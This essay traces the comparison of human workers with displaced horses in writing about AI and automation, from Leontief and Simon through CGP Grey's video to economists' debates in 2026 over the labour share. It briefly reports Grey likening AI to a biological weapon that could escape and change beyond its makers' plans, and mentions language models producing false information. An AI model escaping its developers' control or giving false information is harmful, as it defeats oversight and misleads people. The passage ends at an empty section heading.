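# The comparison of human workers with horses in popular writing about AI, from Wassily Leontief to "Humans Need Not Apply"

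## Where does the comparison between workers and horses come from?

The horse comparison is the argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could do to human workers what engines did to working horses. Through most of the nineteenth century, new machines, including railways, created more work for American horses. Cars, trucks and tractors then replaced them, and by 1960 the country had little economic use for horses. People who draw the comparison conclude that we can't assume a machine that can do most of what people do will raise the demand for human labour, even though earlier machines did so for two centuries. The economist Wassily Leontief gave the argument its best-known form around 1980, and CGP Grey's YouTube video "Humans Need Not Apply" brought it to a mass audience in 2014.

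Leontief, who died in 1999, studied in Leningrad and Berlin and made his career in the United States, at Harvard and then at New York University. He won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for input-output analysis, a way of tabulating what each industry buys from every other industry.

### The first versions

The comparison predates Leontief. On 12 May 1965 Yale Brozen, a business economist at the University of Chicago, gave a lecture on why people feared automation. Chicago Booth has published an edited version as *Don’t Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*. One fear Brozen listed was that machines able to outperform human intelligence would make people obsolete, as the tractor and the automobile had made horses obsolete. He thought this was wrong, but he evidently considered it a common belief. The same year Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, published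 *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. According to Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), Simon wondered in the first chapter what had become of the horses and their jobs.

Leontief's first use of the comparison is harder to date. Porter (2016), in the New York Times column *Jobs threatened by machines*, placed it 35 years earlier, in about 1981. *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, by Brynjolfsson and McAfee, gives 1983. One later essay gives 1966, possibly from the publication date of the first volume of Leontief's *Essays in Economics*. By then he had been writing for years about technological unemployment, the lasting loss of work to machines that do it more cheaply. His article "Machines and Man", in Scientific American (1952), discussed whether automatic control would cause it. But the earliest text in which he can be shown to have compared workers with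 horses is his May 1979 testimony to the Joint Economic Committee (1979) of Congress, which he turned into a short article for the magazine *Challenge* that autumn.

### Output per horse

Horses first appear in that article to make a point about statistics. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) criticised the usual measure of labour productivity, output divided by the number of workers or hours worked. He began with telephone exchanges, where a million long-distance calls had needed several thousand operators thirty years earlier but needed a few dozen by 1979. Calls per operator had risen sharply, and the figure would become infinite once no operators were left.

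Leontief then applied the same calculation to farms. In an invented example, a farm harvests 100 units of grain a year. With 20 horses, output per horse is 5. If the farmer buys tractors and keeps only 5 horses, and the harvest stays the same, output per horse rises to 20. The horses' "productivity" has quadrupled while three-quarters of them have gone. Meanwhile, output per tractor falls as the farmer buys more of them, from 100 with one tractor to 25 with four. Judged by these figures alone, the horses seem to be getting better and the tractors worse. But the farmer cares about the cost of ploughing the field with horses compared with tractors, and Leontief noted that horses were steadily becoming less competitive on that measure.

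So a rise in output per worker doesn't show whether employers still need the workers. Output per worker can rise because they need fewer of them, but it also rises when people get better tools and higher wages, as they had for most of the period Leontief was describing.

Leontief was worried in 1979 because the working week had stopped getting shorter. As machines displaced labour, people had taken part of the gain as leisure, which he called "voluntary" technological unemployment. The average week in manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but in 1977 the normal week was still 41.8 hours. He expected involuntary technological unemployment to follow. His remedy was shorter hours together with public income support, and he doubted that the market would bring this about on its own. But "human beings are not horses", he wrote, because they can reason and vote.

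### The full argument

In September 1982, with American unemployment above 10 per cent, Leontief brought the subject to more readers with *The Distribution of Work and Income* in Scientific American. Earlier machines had replaced muscle, but he argued that computers were taking over the work of the nervous system, in offices as well as factories, and that human labour would probably not remain the principal factor of production. He wrote that "everyone would starve in Paradise" if machines did everything and people had no income except wages.

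The economist Timothy Taylor quotes this article at length in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), and the only horses in those passages are a team on an Iowa farm. Leontief uses the farm as an example of a painless transition. Fifty years earlier, the family had worked 75 or 80 hours a week with its horses. By 1982 the farm was fully mechanised and the family worked far less. Its labour perhaps earned no more than before, but it lived much better because it also owned the machines. Taylor reasonably objects that farming employed 25 to 30 per cent of American workers at the start of that period and 2 or 3 per cent at the end. Something like nine in ten of the family's neighbours had therefore left the land and had to find other jobs. The horses owned nothing and could do little other work, so they could not adapt as either the family or the neighbours did.

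The comparison appears in full the following year, in Leontief's chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). The volume came out of a National Academy of Engineering symposium. *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?* records that Leontief gave the keynote there. The blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces the text.

Leontief conceded that steam engines and their successors had not made workers less important, because somebody had to control the machinery, and that took more and more thought. Economists call an input a substitute if it can replace another in production, as a tractor replaces a plough horse, and a complement if it makes another more valuable. Engines were a substitute for human muscle and a complement to human minds, and on balance wages rose. Leontief claimed that computers substitute for minds too.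 He argued that any worker who follows specific instructions could in principle lose their job to a machine, and that the role of human labour would shrink just as the role of horses on farms was "first diminished and then eliminated".

Leontief argued that no general law guarantees that displaced workers will find jobs in other industries. He compared the usual claim that they will to asserting that horses put out of work in transport and agriculture must have had some other productive use.

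He also did not think lower pay would solve the problem. A farmer could put off buying a tractor by cutting the oats ration, and an employer can put off automating if wages fall. The delay is temporary, because tractors keep improving without any obvious limit, whereas rations can only fall so far. He added that the limits are narrow for people. The argument depends heavily on this limit to cuts, which comes from upkeep cost, the cost of keeping a worker alive and working. That means feed, stabling and care for a horse, and a subsistence wage for a person.

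Left to itself, then, the market would deal with surplus workers as it had dealt with surplus horses. Leontief's solution was political. He joked that if horses had been able to vote, Congress could have kept 20 million of them at pasture and charged it to the military budget. In an April 1983 newsletter piece, which Conversable Economist also quotes, he wrote more bluntly that getting rid of the horses caused no political trouble "since horses don't vote".

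Later retellings tend to omit two points from Leontief's 1983 chapter. He thought machines could not replace creative imagination, though he added that only a few outstanding people are generally recognised for theirs. His forecast covered pay as well as jobs. Competition had raised the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, and he expected competition to start lowering it.

### What happened to the horses

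The number of horses in America grew throughout the railway age. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, two researchers at MIT, report that the number of horses and mules rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Railways did destroy some horse jobs. In England, 29 daily coaches ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and by 1833 there was one. But trains stopped at stations, and goods still had to be hauled to and from them. Locomotives therefore replaced coach horses but increased the demand for cart horses, which had far more work to do.

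The number of horses in America peaked around 1915 to 1920, but figures for the peak differ. For 1915, a reader's comment in Marginal Revolution's *From the comments* gives 26.5 million, while the magazine Commonweal gives about 20 million. Mules probably account for most of the difference, since American farms kept roughly five million of them and only the higher figure seems to include them. The comment and Brynjolfsson and McAfee both give about 3 million for 1960, while Commonweal gives 4.5 million for 1959. The fall from the highest figure to the lowest is close to nine-tenths. Numbers have since recovered somewhat because people keep horses as pets.

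Tractors took decades to replace horses on American farms. Steckel and White note in a paper on farm mechanisation that horses and mules were still the main source of power on these farms around 1900. The first petrol tractors were huge machines that could plough but could not work between rows of growing crops, so anyone judging by them would have thought the horse safe. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode write in *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) that the first general-purpose tractor able to work between rows was the Farmall of 1924. Rubber tyres and better hitches came later. Even in 1940, more than half of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor.

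The economic historian Gregory Clark gave the most concise account of the mechanism in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution, but had fallen below two million by 1924. Clark observes that there was always a wage at which all those horses could have stayed in work, but it was "so low that it did not pay for their feed". He accepts that a falling wage will clear any surplus of labour, as economists often say, but the wage that clears it can be lower than the cost of upkeep.

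This is also why comparative advantage did not keep horses in work. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers do, even if another producer is better at making everything. A horse can have a comparative advantage in a task and still do work worth less than its upkeep.

### The economists' reply, and Leontief's forecast

Most economists of Leontief's day rejected the comparison. One obvious reason, given in Commonweal, is that people can retrain for many kinds of jobs, while a horse can only pull and carry. The more theoretical objection was that fears like Leontief's rest on the "lump of labour" fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work, so that any work a machine does is lost to people. In an article now hosted by the Philadelphia Fed, Brynjolfsson and McAfee give the standard correction: better technology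 lowers costs and prices, so people buy more, and producing more takes more labour. Brozen supported this argument with figures showing that between 1919 and 1962 the hours of work needed per unit of American output fell by 67 per cent, while the number of jobs rose from 42 million to 68 million.

This criticism of Leontief is only partly right. Taylor is correct that the 1982 article has very little about new industries, but in the 1983 chapter Leontief discussed the shift of spending and jobs into services. He thought this shift would slow once services made up most of output, and that computers were replacing people in services even faster than in factories. That is a claim about which jobs machines can do, and it can be true even if the amount of work isn't fixed. Horses lost the work of hauling and ploughing even though demand for it was never fixed.

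Simon's reply went deeper, and it came before any of these texts. As Digitopoly retells it, he imagined an economy with a single good, made with labour and capital. Competition drives the cost of a unit down to its price, which he set at 1:

w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

Here w is the wage, a the labour needed per unit, r the interest rate and b the capital needed per unit. With made-up values of 0.5 for both a and b and an interest rate of 10 per cent, capital costs 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for labour, and the wage is 0.9. If a new technique cuts a to 0.4, labour still gets 0.45, but for fewer hours, so the wage rises to 1.125. If the technique instead cuts b to 0.4, the wage rises to 1.12. As long as the interest rate stays constant, technical progress can only raise wages. Simon saw one exception, a technique that needs so much capital that it makes capital scarce and pushes interest rates up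 sharply.

The result depends on the assumptions that labour is the only input in fixed supply, so all the gains go to labour, and that savers provide as much capital as anyone wants at the going rate. In a comment under the Digitopoly post, the economist Ben Moll wrote that he and two colleagues get a different result by assuming that the supply of capital is less than perfectly elastic, so that getting more of it means paying a higher return.

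Simon also answered his own question about the horses. Their existence depended on the market, so when demand for them fell, the supply soon fell too. The supply of labour need not fall with demand. The difference is real, but I doubt it comforts anyone who fears for wages, because if demand for labour drops and the workforce stays the same size, pay or employment has to fall. Leontief used the same fact for the opposite purpose in 1983, warning of involuntary unemployment unless the supply of labour somehow adjusted.

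Later unemployment figures supported Simon. In 1982 Leontief had pointed to a chronic increase in joblessness from one business cycle to the next. The American rate stayed above 10 per cent until June 1983, but the increase from cycle to cycle then stopped. In Conversable Economist, Taylor lists several later periods when the rate was 5.5 per cent or lower: the late 1980s, the mid-1990s, the mid-2000s and again from February 2015, soon after Grey's video had made the comparison popular. Taylor gives Leontief more credit on who would gain, because income inequality had widened since 1982 and opportunities for low-skilled workers had shrunk.

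## What does "Humans Need Not Apply" argue, and how have its predictions fared?

"Humans Need Not Apply" is a 15-minute film about automation, released on 13 August 2014 by CGP Grey, a YouTuber who makes explanatory videos. Grey argues that machines will soon make a large part of the workforce unemployable, and he uses the comparison with horses to answer people who think new jobs will always turn up.

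### Muscles, minds and two horses

Grey starts with the tools people have built over thousands of years. These "mechanical muscles", as he calls them, took over physical work and left people free to specialise, and living standards rose. Engineers are now building "mechanical minds", which he expects to reduce the demand for human thinking.

Leontief had made the same move from physical to mental work in 1983. Grey doesn't name him, and the links and credits under the video, which HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Humans Need Not Apply* reproduces, list robot makers, film clips and a piece of music but no economist. The comparison had been circulating for about fifty years by the time the video came out, so the resemblance doesn't show that Grey got it from Leontief.

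"Humans Need Not Apply" includes a conversation between two horses in the early 1900s. One worries that the new machines will make horses unnecessary. The other answers that technology has only made their lives easier so far. Horses used to carry mail across the continent and soldiers into battle, it says, and now they have comfortable jobs in cities, which are growing and will need more horses than ever. It adds that if the car catches on, there will be new jobs for horses that they can't yet imagine.

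The second horse describes the past correctly, but its forecast is wrong, since the number of horses peaked in 1915. Grey then says that no law of economics gives horses more and better jobs as technology improves. He adds that such a law sounds silly when applied to horses, but people find it plausible when applied to themselves.

The horse comparison works as a counterexample to the argument that machines will always create enough work because they always have. The same reasoning about horses in 1900 would have been wrong. Grey also uses the comparison to make a point about blame. Horses are unemployable through no laziness of their own, because there is little work a horse can do that "pays for its housing and hay", a line that the Kottke blog quotes in *Humans need not apply*. This upkeep cost argument shows that a worker can lose all economic value without being at fault.

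But the story can't show that this will happen to people. Engines only had to match horses at pulling and carrying. To replace people in the same way, machines would have to match them at nearly everything employers pay for, and do it for less than a person needs to live on. Grey assumes they will when he tells the horse story, and he spends most of the rest of the film trying to support that assumption.

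### From drivers to composers

He cites machines that already worked in 2014, beginning with Baxter, a cheap two-armed factory robot, and driverless vehicles, which he calls "autos". He extrapolates from about three million American transport workers to 70 million worldwide. Unions may object, but Mic's *A Simple Video Explains Exactly Why We All Need to Worry* quotes his reply that "workers always lose and economics always wins".

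Grey then turns to desk workers. He says software can do clerical work and lawyers' simpler paperwork. IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was learning to advise doctors. Grey also says that stock-trading programs that taught themselves to trade now deal mostly with one another, and that the floor of the New York exchange has become a set for television broadcasts. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Bots already dominate the stock exchanges. Your job is next*, picked out the passage on stock trading and noted that journalism was also on Grey's list.

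Grey discusses artists last. He tells anyone who feels safe as a "special creative snowflake" that they are not that special, and points out that a program composed the background music.

He explained ten years later that he put the physical machines first because viewers could see them. He most wanted to reach people watching at a computer, who assumed that automation affected only other people.

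The film connects these examples with two general claims, that technology improves faster than biology can and that the cheaper method always wins. Grey uses them to argue that automation is inevitable, but neither shows when it will happen or how much of a job a given machine can do. Grey describes much of the working automation in labs and warehouses as proof of concept. A program that sorts legal documents does part of a lawyer's job, but the film moves quickly from automating such tasks to automating whole jobs.

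Grey's forecast is more careful than many summaries of it. He predicts that machines will push people out "not immediately, not everywhere, but in large enough numbers" to be a serious problem. Unlike Leontief, who had proposed shorter hours and public income support, Grey offers no remedy and ends by asking viewers to start thinking about one.

### The 45 per cent

Near the end, Grey gives his best-known figure, saying that 45 per cent of the workforce is in jobs that machines could take. He compares this with the Great Depression, when he says unemployment reached 25 per cent.

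Grey's figure of 45 per cent comes from a list of American occupations ranked by how many people do them, with transport at the top. Barker explains in *Humans Need Not Apply* that the first fairly new occupation on the list is computer programmer, at number 33. The 32 above it had all existed in some form for a century, and together they account for 45 per cent of jobs. Miessler (2014), in *How Vulnerable is Our Economy to Automation?*, believed that the data came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is likely.

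Grey reached 45 per cent by adding up the biggest old occupations, almost all of which he judged to be targets for automation. Nobody had estimated that machines could do that share of jobs. If everyone else stayed in work, 56 per cent of the people in those occupations would have to be out of work at the same time to match the Depression's 25 per cent unemployment.

This figure is easy to confuse with another, 47 per cent, that was also circulating in 2014. Slate (2014) opened its item on the video with the 47 per cent figure, citing a January story in the Economist. That number came from the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who had tried to estimate how open each of 702 occupations was to computerisation, using a method that can be disputed.

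The list does support the separate claim that new kinds of work employ few people. Anyone who expects new occupations to employ millions of displaced drivers and shop assistants has to explain why they still employed so few people in 2014. Even for this claim, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because old job titles can cover new work. For example, nursing counts as the same occupation in 2014 as in 1914.

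### Reception and new titles

The video had 1.5 million views within four days and more than 18 million by June 2026. Most of the press admired it. Vice recommended it on the day it came out, and Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called it terrifying. The American Alliance of Museums assigned it to museum staff in *Futurist Friday* and warned them not to be complacent about their uniquely human skills. The Verge wrote that the ending might be too pessimistic but accepted the thesis.

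Grey has said that people he meets at conferences often tell him the video introduced them to the idea of technological unemployment. Many of them will therefore have first encountered the idea alongside the comparison with horses.

Grey has since retitled the video to mention horses. It was called "Automation: How Humans Became Horses" by October 2025 and "Humans Are Becoming Horses" by January 2026. He has also used the title "What Happened to Horses Is Happening to Us".

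### An economist's reply

The economist Joshua Gans wrote the most careful early response, *The ownership of the machines*, that August on Digitopoly, a blog he shared with Erik Brynjolfsson. Gans begins by objecting that horses were never labour but capital, like the engines that replaced them. In that switch, people who had invested in horses lost money, while those who had invested in wheels made money.

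This shows who bore the loss, but it doesn't do much to protect workers. Much like Gregory Clark before him, Gans argues that horses lost because their cost could fall only so far, and he then applies the same test to people. A robot displaces a worker if it does the job better and the worker can't compete even at the lowest possible wage, which may be set by law, subsistence or the worker's other options. Readers on Hacker News, a technology forum, later had the same argument. One said that horses were tools, not workers, and others replied that employers use workers as tools too.

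Gans thought that routine jobs failed the test in 2014 and that journalism and most of a lawyer's work passed it, though he allowed that this could change. A commenter who dealt with bankruptcy lawyers for a living thought his standard for replacing lawyers was too high, because most clients would choose a program that did a slightly worse job for $50 over a lawyer who charged $1,500.

Gans replies that people, unlike horses, are consumers. If displaced workers have no money, firms lose customers who would have valued a product at more than it costs to make, and Gans doubts that so large an opportunity would go unused under capitalism. He expects governments to move money from the employed to the unemployed, because businesses and consumers would both want it.

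People can also own the machines. Suppose a robot does a worker's job better than the worker. If the worker buys it, the employer can hire the two together and share in the gain, but if the employer buys it, the worker gets nothing. Gans concludes that the worker will pay more for the robot than the employer will. He cites the washing machine as a precedent, since it usually ended up belonging to the person who had done the washing. He adds that journalists use Google's search engine as if it were their own.

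The bidding argument assumes, though Gans doesn't spell it out, that the worker complements the robot by adding something it lacks. Suppose, using invented figures, that a worker with a robot earns 60 and leaves the employer 40. The worker would then pay up to 60 for the robot. If the employer could make 90 by running the robot without the worker, owning it would be worth only 50 more than hiring the worker, so the worker would win the auction. At 100 the two bids would be equal, and above 100 the employer would win. The worker therefore wins only if the worker and the robot together produce more than the robot alone. A horse added nothing to a tractor, and Grey claims that many people will be in the same position.

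Commenters under the post raised the simpler problem that displaced workers may have no money to bid with. One, Pádraig, pointed out that households and businesses bought the washing machines, not the poor people they would otherwise have paid to do the washing. Displaced workers don't own Google either. Another commenter expected the gap to widen by itself, since every robot the rich buy lowers the income that workers might have used to buy one. Somebody answered that workers could lease a robot or borrow to buy it. That is true as long as the robot earns more than the repayments, which is doubtful if anyone with a loan can buy the same model and compete.

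Pádraig also doubted that businesses would pay to keep their customers solvent. All firms gain if displaced workers have money to spend, but each does best if the others provide the money. Gans accepts that this leaves the state to provide it, so his optimism, like Leontief's, depends on politics.

### The examples since 2014

Grey revisited the video in August 2024 with Myke Hurley, his co-host on the podcast Cortex. In the episode, *Is AI Still Doom?*, he says that most of the video holds up and that it gets better as it goes on. He considers the early part, on physical machines, the weakest.

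He had expected driverless taxis to be common everywhere within ten years. In 2024 he spent months around Phoenix, where the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, were so ordinary that he never got round to trying one. But San Francisco was the only other city he knew of that had them, and he conceded his timeline had been much too short.

According to Grey, "the wrongest thing I've said in the video" was that driverless cars don't need to be perfect, only better than people. He hadn't realized how much people would demand perfection. He suspects that they prefer a larger risk they control to a smaller one that someone else controls, while Hurley thinks they want a person to blame.

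Hurley also compared the press coverage to that of plane crashes, since every accident a driverless car causes gets its own article. Grey used a car with a test version of self-driving software and was impressed by how much it had improved in a few months. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, had replaced the hand-written code. It had learned from video of human drivers, and the car now merged and handled stop signs much as a person would.

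Baxter did worse. Grey had argued that a slow robot would still pay for itself if it was cheap enough, but too few factories bought Baxter, and its maker, Rethink Robotics, closed in October 2018. Watson's use in medicine was also short-lived. The MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas dropped its Watson project, and in 2022 IBM sold the data and analytics business of its Watson health division to an investment firm.

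Yet Grey had also correctly predicted, in passing, that people would have a doctor on their phone, though he picked the wrong machine. By 2024 he was asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, serious medical questions and found its opinion worth having.

The video's claims about writing and music now look cautious. Its examples were programs that wrote formulaic news stories or piano pieces. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and services such as Suno now produce a complete song with vocals from a typed description. Hurley remembers watching the video in 2014 and telling a friend that automation would never take his job. Grey was delighted to hear this because Hurley was the viewer he had in mind.

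Grey said in 2024 that physical automation had gone more slowly than he expected, and that software had also been slow until two years of "terrifyingly fast" progress. He had presented the threats in roughly the reverse order. A Hacker News commenter had noticed the same pattern in Amazon's warehouses, where computers did almost all the thinking and people picked up what they were told to.

Grey still holds that economics always wins, but he now says that adoption only begins when a machine has become cheaper and faster than a person, and that it then takes longer than one would think. Organisations tend to leave a working system alone, so he expects new organisations, built without the old systems, to replace them. Tractors took decades to replace horses on American farms, which supports his view. But allowing for such delays makes his forecast harder to test, because a decade of slow adoption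 could mean that he was early or wrong.

The two hosts disagreed about what comes next. Hurley still expected AI to take jobs, but fewer than he had feared in 2022, because language models produce false information and people expect computers to be right. Grey was far gloomier, though he said he had never wanted Hurley to be right so much. He no longer worried mainly about employment. He compared AI to a biological weapon, which can escape and then change in ways its makers never planned, and he thought most possible outcomes were extremely bad for humanity.

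## How have journalists and AI developers used the comparison, and what do job figures show?

Within a year of Grey's video, several writers were using the comparison in their own arguments. The journalist Derek Thompson used it in "A World Without Work", published in The Atlantic in summer 2015, to question whether new work always appears. In the passage that Longreads excerpted, he tells the familiar story of the horse's rise and decline, covering war horses and tanks as well as farms and tractors.

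Thompson accepted that people can do far more than horses, but argued that most jobs use little of what people can do. The four most common American occupations (retail salesperson, cashier, food and drink server, office clerk) employed 15.4 million people, and Frey and Osborne had rated all four as highly susceptible to automation. Like Grey, Thompson doubted that new industries would absorb these workers, and he wrote that nine in ten workers were in occupations that had existed a century earlier.

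Brynjolfsson and McAfee put the comparison in the title of a Foreign Affairs article that year, *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* They accept that unlimited human wants don't guarantee work for people, just as growing demand for transport didn't save the horse. But they think people differ from horses in several ways, the most important being that people want some things from other people. Audiences go to plays and matches to see human ability, and a good therapist forms a bond with a client. People could also do many things that machines couldn't. In 2015 no robot could clear a table as well as a busboy, and people had more common sense and better ideas. Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought machines were unlikely to take over from human labour within a decade, and they were right about the decade that has now passed.

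The other differences Brynjolfsson and McAfee list between people and horses matter most if labour does lose its value. People can own capital, so they could live on income from the machines. Because the poorer half of most societies has owned little more than 5 per cent of the wealth, Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest a "robot dividend" like the one from Alaska's oil fund, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. People can also vote for a dividend or for limits on job-destroying technology, and they can revolt if governments ignore them. Capital, votes and revolts could all bring people an income, but only limits on technology would keep anyone in work. The article is unfair to include voting among the differences Leontief missed, since he had joked about horses and the vote in 1983.

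The economist Brad DeLong was less reassured. His 2015 Equitable Growth post, *Technological Progress Anxiety*, replied to three economic historians who had written that most workers would still have useful tasks in a highly automated economy. DeLong replaced "workers" with "horses" and observed that somebody could have written the same sentence a century earlier, around the time of "peak horse". He asked what "peak human" would look like. In the World Economic Forum's reprint, he also makes Leontief's point that earlier machines needed human minds to control them and that computers may not. His one hope was that machines would cut the price of goods faster than they cut the value of the typical worker's labour.

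Liu et al. (2025) give some support to the idea that AI differs from earlier technology. They find that over two centuries new technology consistently raised demand for better-educated and better-paid occupations, and they project that AI will do the reverse. Their result is about which workers gain relative to others, so it does not show whether total demand for labour will fall.

### Banks, software companies and coachmen

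Goldman Sachs played down the comparison. In January 2026 two of its analysts estimated that AI would displace 6 to 7 per cent of jobs over the whole adoption period and add about 0.6 percentage points, or roughly a million people, to unemployment at the peak. *Humans could go the way of horses* (Edwards, 2026) sums up their answer to fears of a job apocalypse as "Quite, but not too much". The analysts think AI could automate a quarter of all working hours, but they based their estimate of job losses on the past relationship between productivity gains and displacement. That method assumes AI will affect jobs as earlier technology did, which people who compare workers with horses dispute.

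Goldman's analysts also say that only 40 per cent of workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago. Thompson put the share in occupations that existed a century ago at 90 per cent. The figures probably differ because he counted broad occupations and they counted narrow job titles, so neither is a reliable guide to how much new work people will find.

Edwards also corrects the title phrase, which people now widely attribute to Leontief. It shortens Leontief's 1983 sentence about the role of humans as the most important factor of production.

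Microsoft, which sells AI, uses the story of the horse's replacement by the car to discuss human jobs. Its *The Day the Horse Lost Its Job* reports that the number of American firms building horse-drawn carriages fell from 13,800 in 1890 to 90 in 1920. But by a McKinsey estimate, the car created 7.5 million jobs by 1950 and destroyed 623,000. Some of the new jobs were in consumer lending, which few people would have predicted when the first cars appeared. Microsoft also acknowledges that falling demand for horse feed contributed to a farm depression in the 1920s.

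Microsoft's version compares workers to coachmen, while Grey's compares them to horses. Coachmen could become drivers because cars still needed drivers, so Microsoft's comparison fits AI only if AI continues to need people for some tasks.

### Andy Jones on steady progress and sudden replacement

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a five-minute talk called "Horses" in the summer of 2025 and published it that December. He used horses to argue that a technology can improve steadily for a very long time and still replace somebody suddenly, because the moment it overtakes them is what matters to them.

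Jones begins with engines, which improved by about 20 per cent a decade for two centuries after 1700. The improvement had little effect on horses at first. Then, he says, 90 per cent of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

Those dates can't be right. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, gives 27.3 million horses in 1920 and roughly 3 million by 1960. If numbers were still falling in the 1950s, at least 3 million horses were left in 1950, so a 90 per cent fall since 1930 would have had to start from at least 30 million, which is more than the country ever had. According to Thompson's article, nearly half of the horses and mules were gone by the 1930s. Jones says he hopes people will get the two decades that horses had, but the fall of about 90 per cent took some forty years, at an average of a little over 5 per cent a year.

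Steam railways increased the demand for horses, and the engine that later replaced them was a different kind, small enough to fit in a car or a tractor. The general pattern still holds, since the number of horses rose for most of the period in which engines were improving and then collapsed.

Chess is Jones's second example. Programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. By his account, a grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90 per cent ten years later. On the Elo scale, a player with a lead of d points has an expected score of

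1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An expected score of 90 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points, so falling from 90 per cent to 10 per cent takes a swing of about 760 points, which at 50 points a year is about 15 years, not the ten Jones gives. The change also came earlier than Jones says, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But under the Elo formula, steady progress does produce an abrupt change in results. The expected score barely moves for most of a forty-year climb, and nearly all the change happens in the years when the two sides are close.

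Jones's last example is his own work. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff at Anthropic answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. That December Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later it was answering 30,000 a month, and people had stopped asking Jones most of the questions they used to ask him.

Demand rose more than sevenfold, but Claude did all of the extra work and most of the original work. The increase therefore didn't create work for people in the way economists often say it does when something gets cheaper. This is a small, real example of what happened to horses, but it covers one task at one AI company, whose staff are unusually ready to use AI. Jones himself said that answering questions was only ever part of his job.

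Radiology shows that a job can involve much more than the task AI is built to do. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* recalls that ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told hospitals to stop training radiologists, because software would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. More than 500 AI imaging products now have American regulatory clearance, but there is a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against patients' histories, decide what is urgent and sign the reports. Horses did very few tasks, whereas the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu call most jobs bundles of tasks that somebody has to perform together.

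### Does anyone still pay for a person?

Albrecht wrote *You are not a horse* in May 2026 to answer the comparison as a whole. He takes it to mean that demand for human labour falls to zero. For that to happen, he argues, none of the money anyone spends could go to human workers at any point in the supply chain. A cup of coffee contains the labour of the barista, the roaster, the farmer, the trucker and whoever built the truck. All of that labour would have to disappear, along with the human labour in every other product.

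He then notes that customers often spend the money automation saves them on something else. In 1929 Americans spent most of their money on goods. They now spend about two-thirds of it on services, where a larger part of each dollar goes to workers. This gave workers a second sector to move into, which horses did not have.

Suppose, Albrecht says, that AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy entirely. The other 15 per cent of spending goes to things such as elder care, surgery and live performance, and human labour makes up at least 30 per cent of their value. The labour share S is then at least

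S ≥ 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

or 4.5 per cent. He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it is only as firm as the 15 and the 30, and he chose both for illustration.

As he points out, a small share of a much larger economy can still be a lot of money. Total labour income is the labour share multiplied by output. If the share falls from 0.5 to 0.045, output has to grow by 0.5 / 0.045, or about elevenfold, to keep that total constant. American output per hour rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and at that rate elevenfold growth would take about 116 years. An AI that could run 85 per cent of the economy would presumably make output grow much faster, but total labour income would still fall if the labour share fell faster than output grew. Even if the total stayed constant, it would go to whoever worked in the remaining 15 per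 cent of the economy.

Albrecht's definition of going the way of the horse also requires a larger decline than America's horses had undergone by 1960. About 11 per cent of them were left that year, whereas a labour share that drops from 0.5 to 0.045 keeps 9 per cent of its starting value. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one counts animals and the other measures a share of income.

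He regards an essay by the economist Philip Trammell as the best case against him. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) starts by showing why the labour share might stay high. Trammell supposes that a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods are worth ten times as much at first, but an extra unit of them adds only 10e^(−K), which eventually shrinks faster than K grows. If L is fixed, people end up spending nearly all their money on human work. Somebody with warehouses full of luxuries would rather have one concert ticket than twice as many warehouses.

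Trammell doubts this will happen, because the machines will also invent new goods. The original Coca-Cola had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today. Its maker could limit the supply, but other firms kept inventing drinks. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on songs. Their descendants bought cars and smartphones instead. Human services also take up time, so if AI entertainment becomes good enough, people may turn down a human performance even when it is free.

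Albrecht replies that the new goods would have to draw spending away from every kind of human work at once. He cites research in which rising incomes, rather than falling prices, explain over three-quarters of the shift towards services. In experiments, people valued human-made art 44 per cent more when they were the only buyer, and AI-made art 21 per cent more.

The spending data are weaker evidence than they seem, because they can't separate wanting a service from wanting a person to provide it. Until now, anyone who wanted nursing or a haircut had to buy human labour. Trammell also cites a US study in which richer people spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, yet the labour share fell as the country grew richer. The art experiments isolate the preference for human work, but they can't show whether people would still prefer it if a machine made something much better.

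Trammell and Albrecht disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Trammell's forecast is about labour's share of income, and he thinks wages themselves may well rise. He adds that if the share settled very low, say below 5 per cent, the effects on inequality and influence would be much the same as at zero. Albrecht's floor for the share is 4.5 per cent, which is below that threshold.

### Jobs, pay and the labour share in 2026

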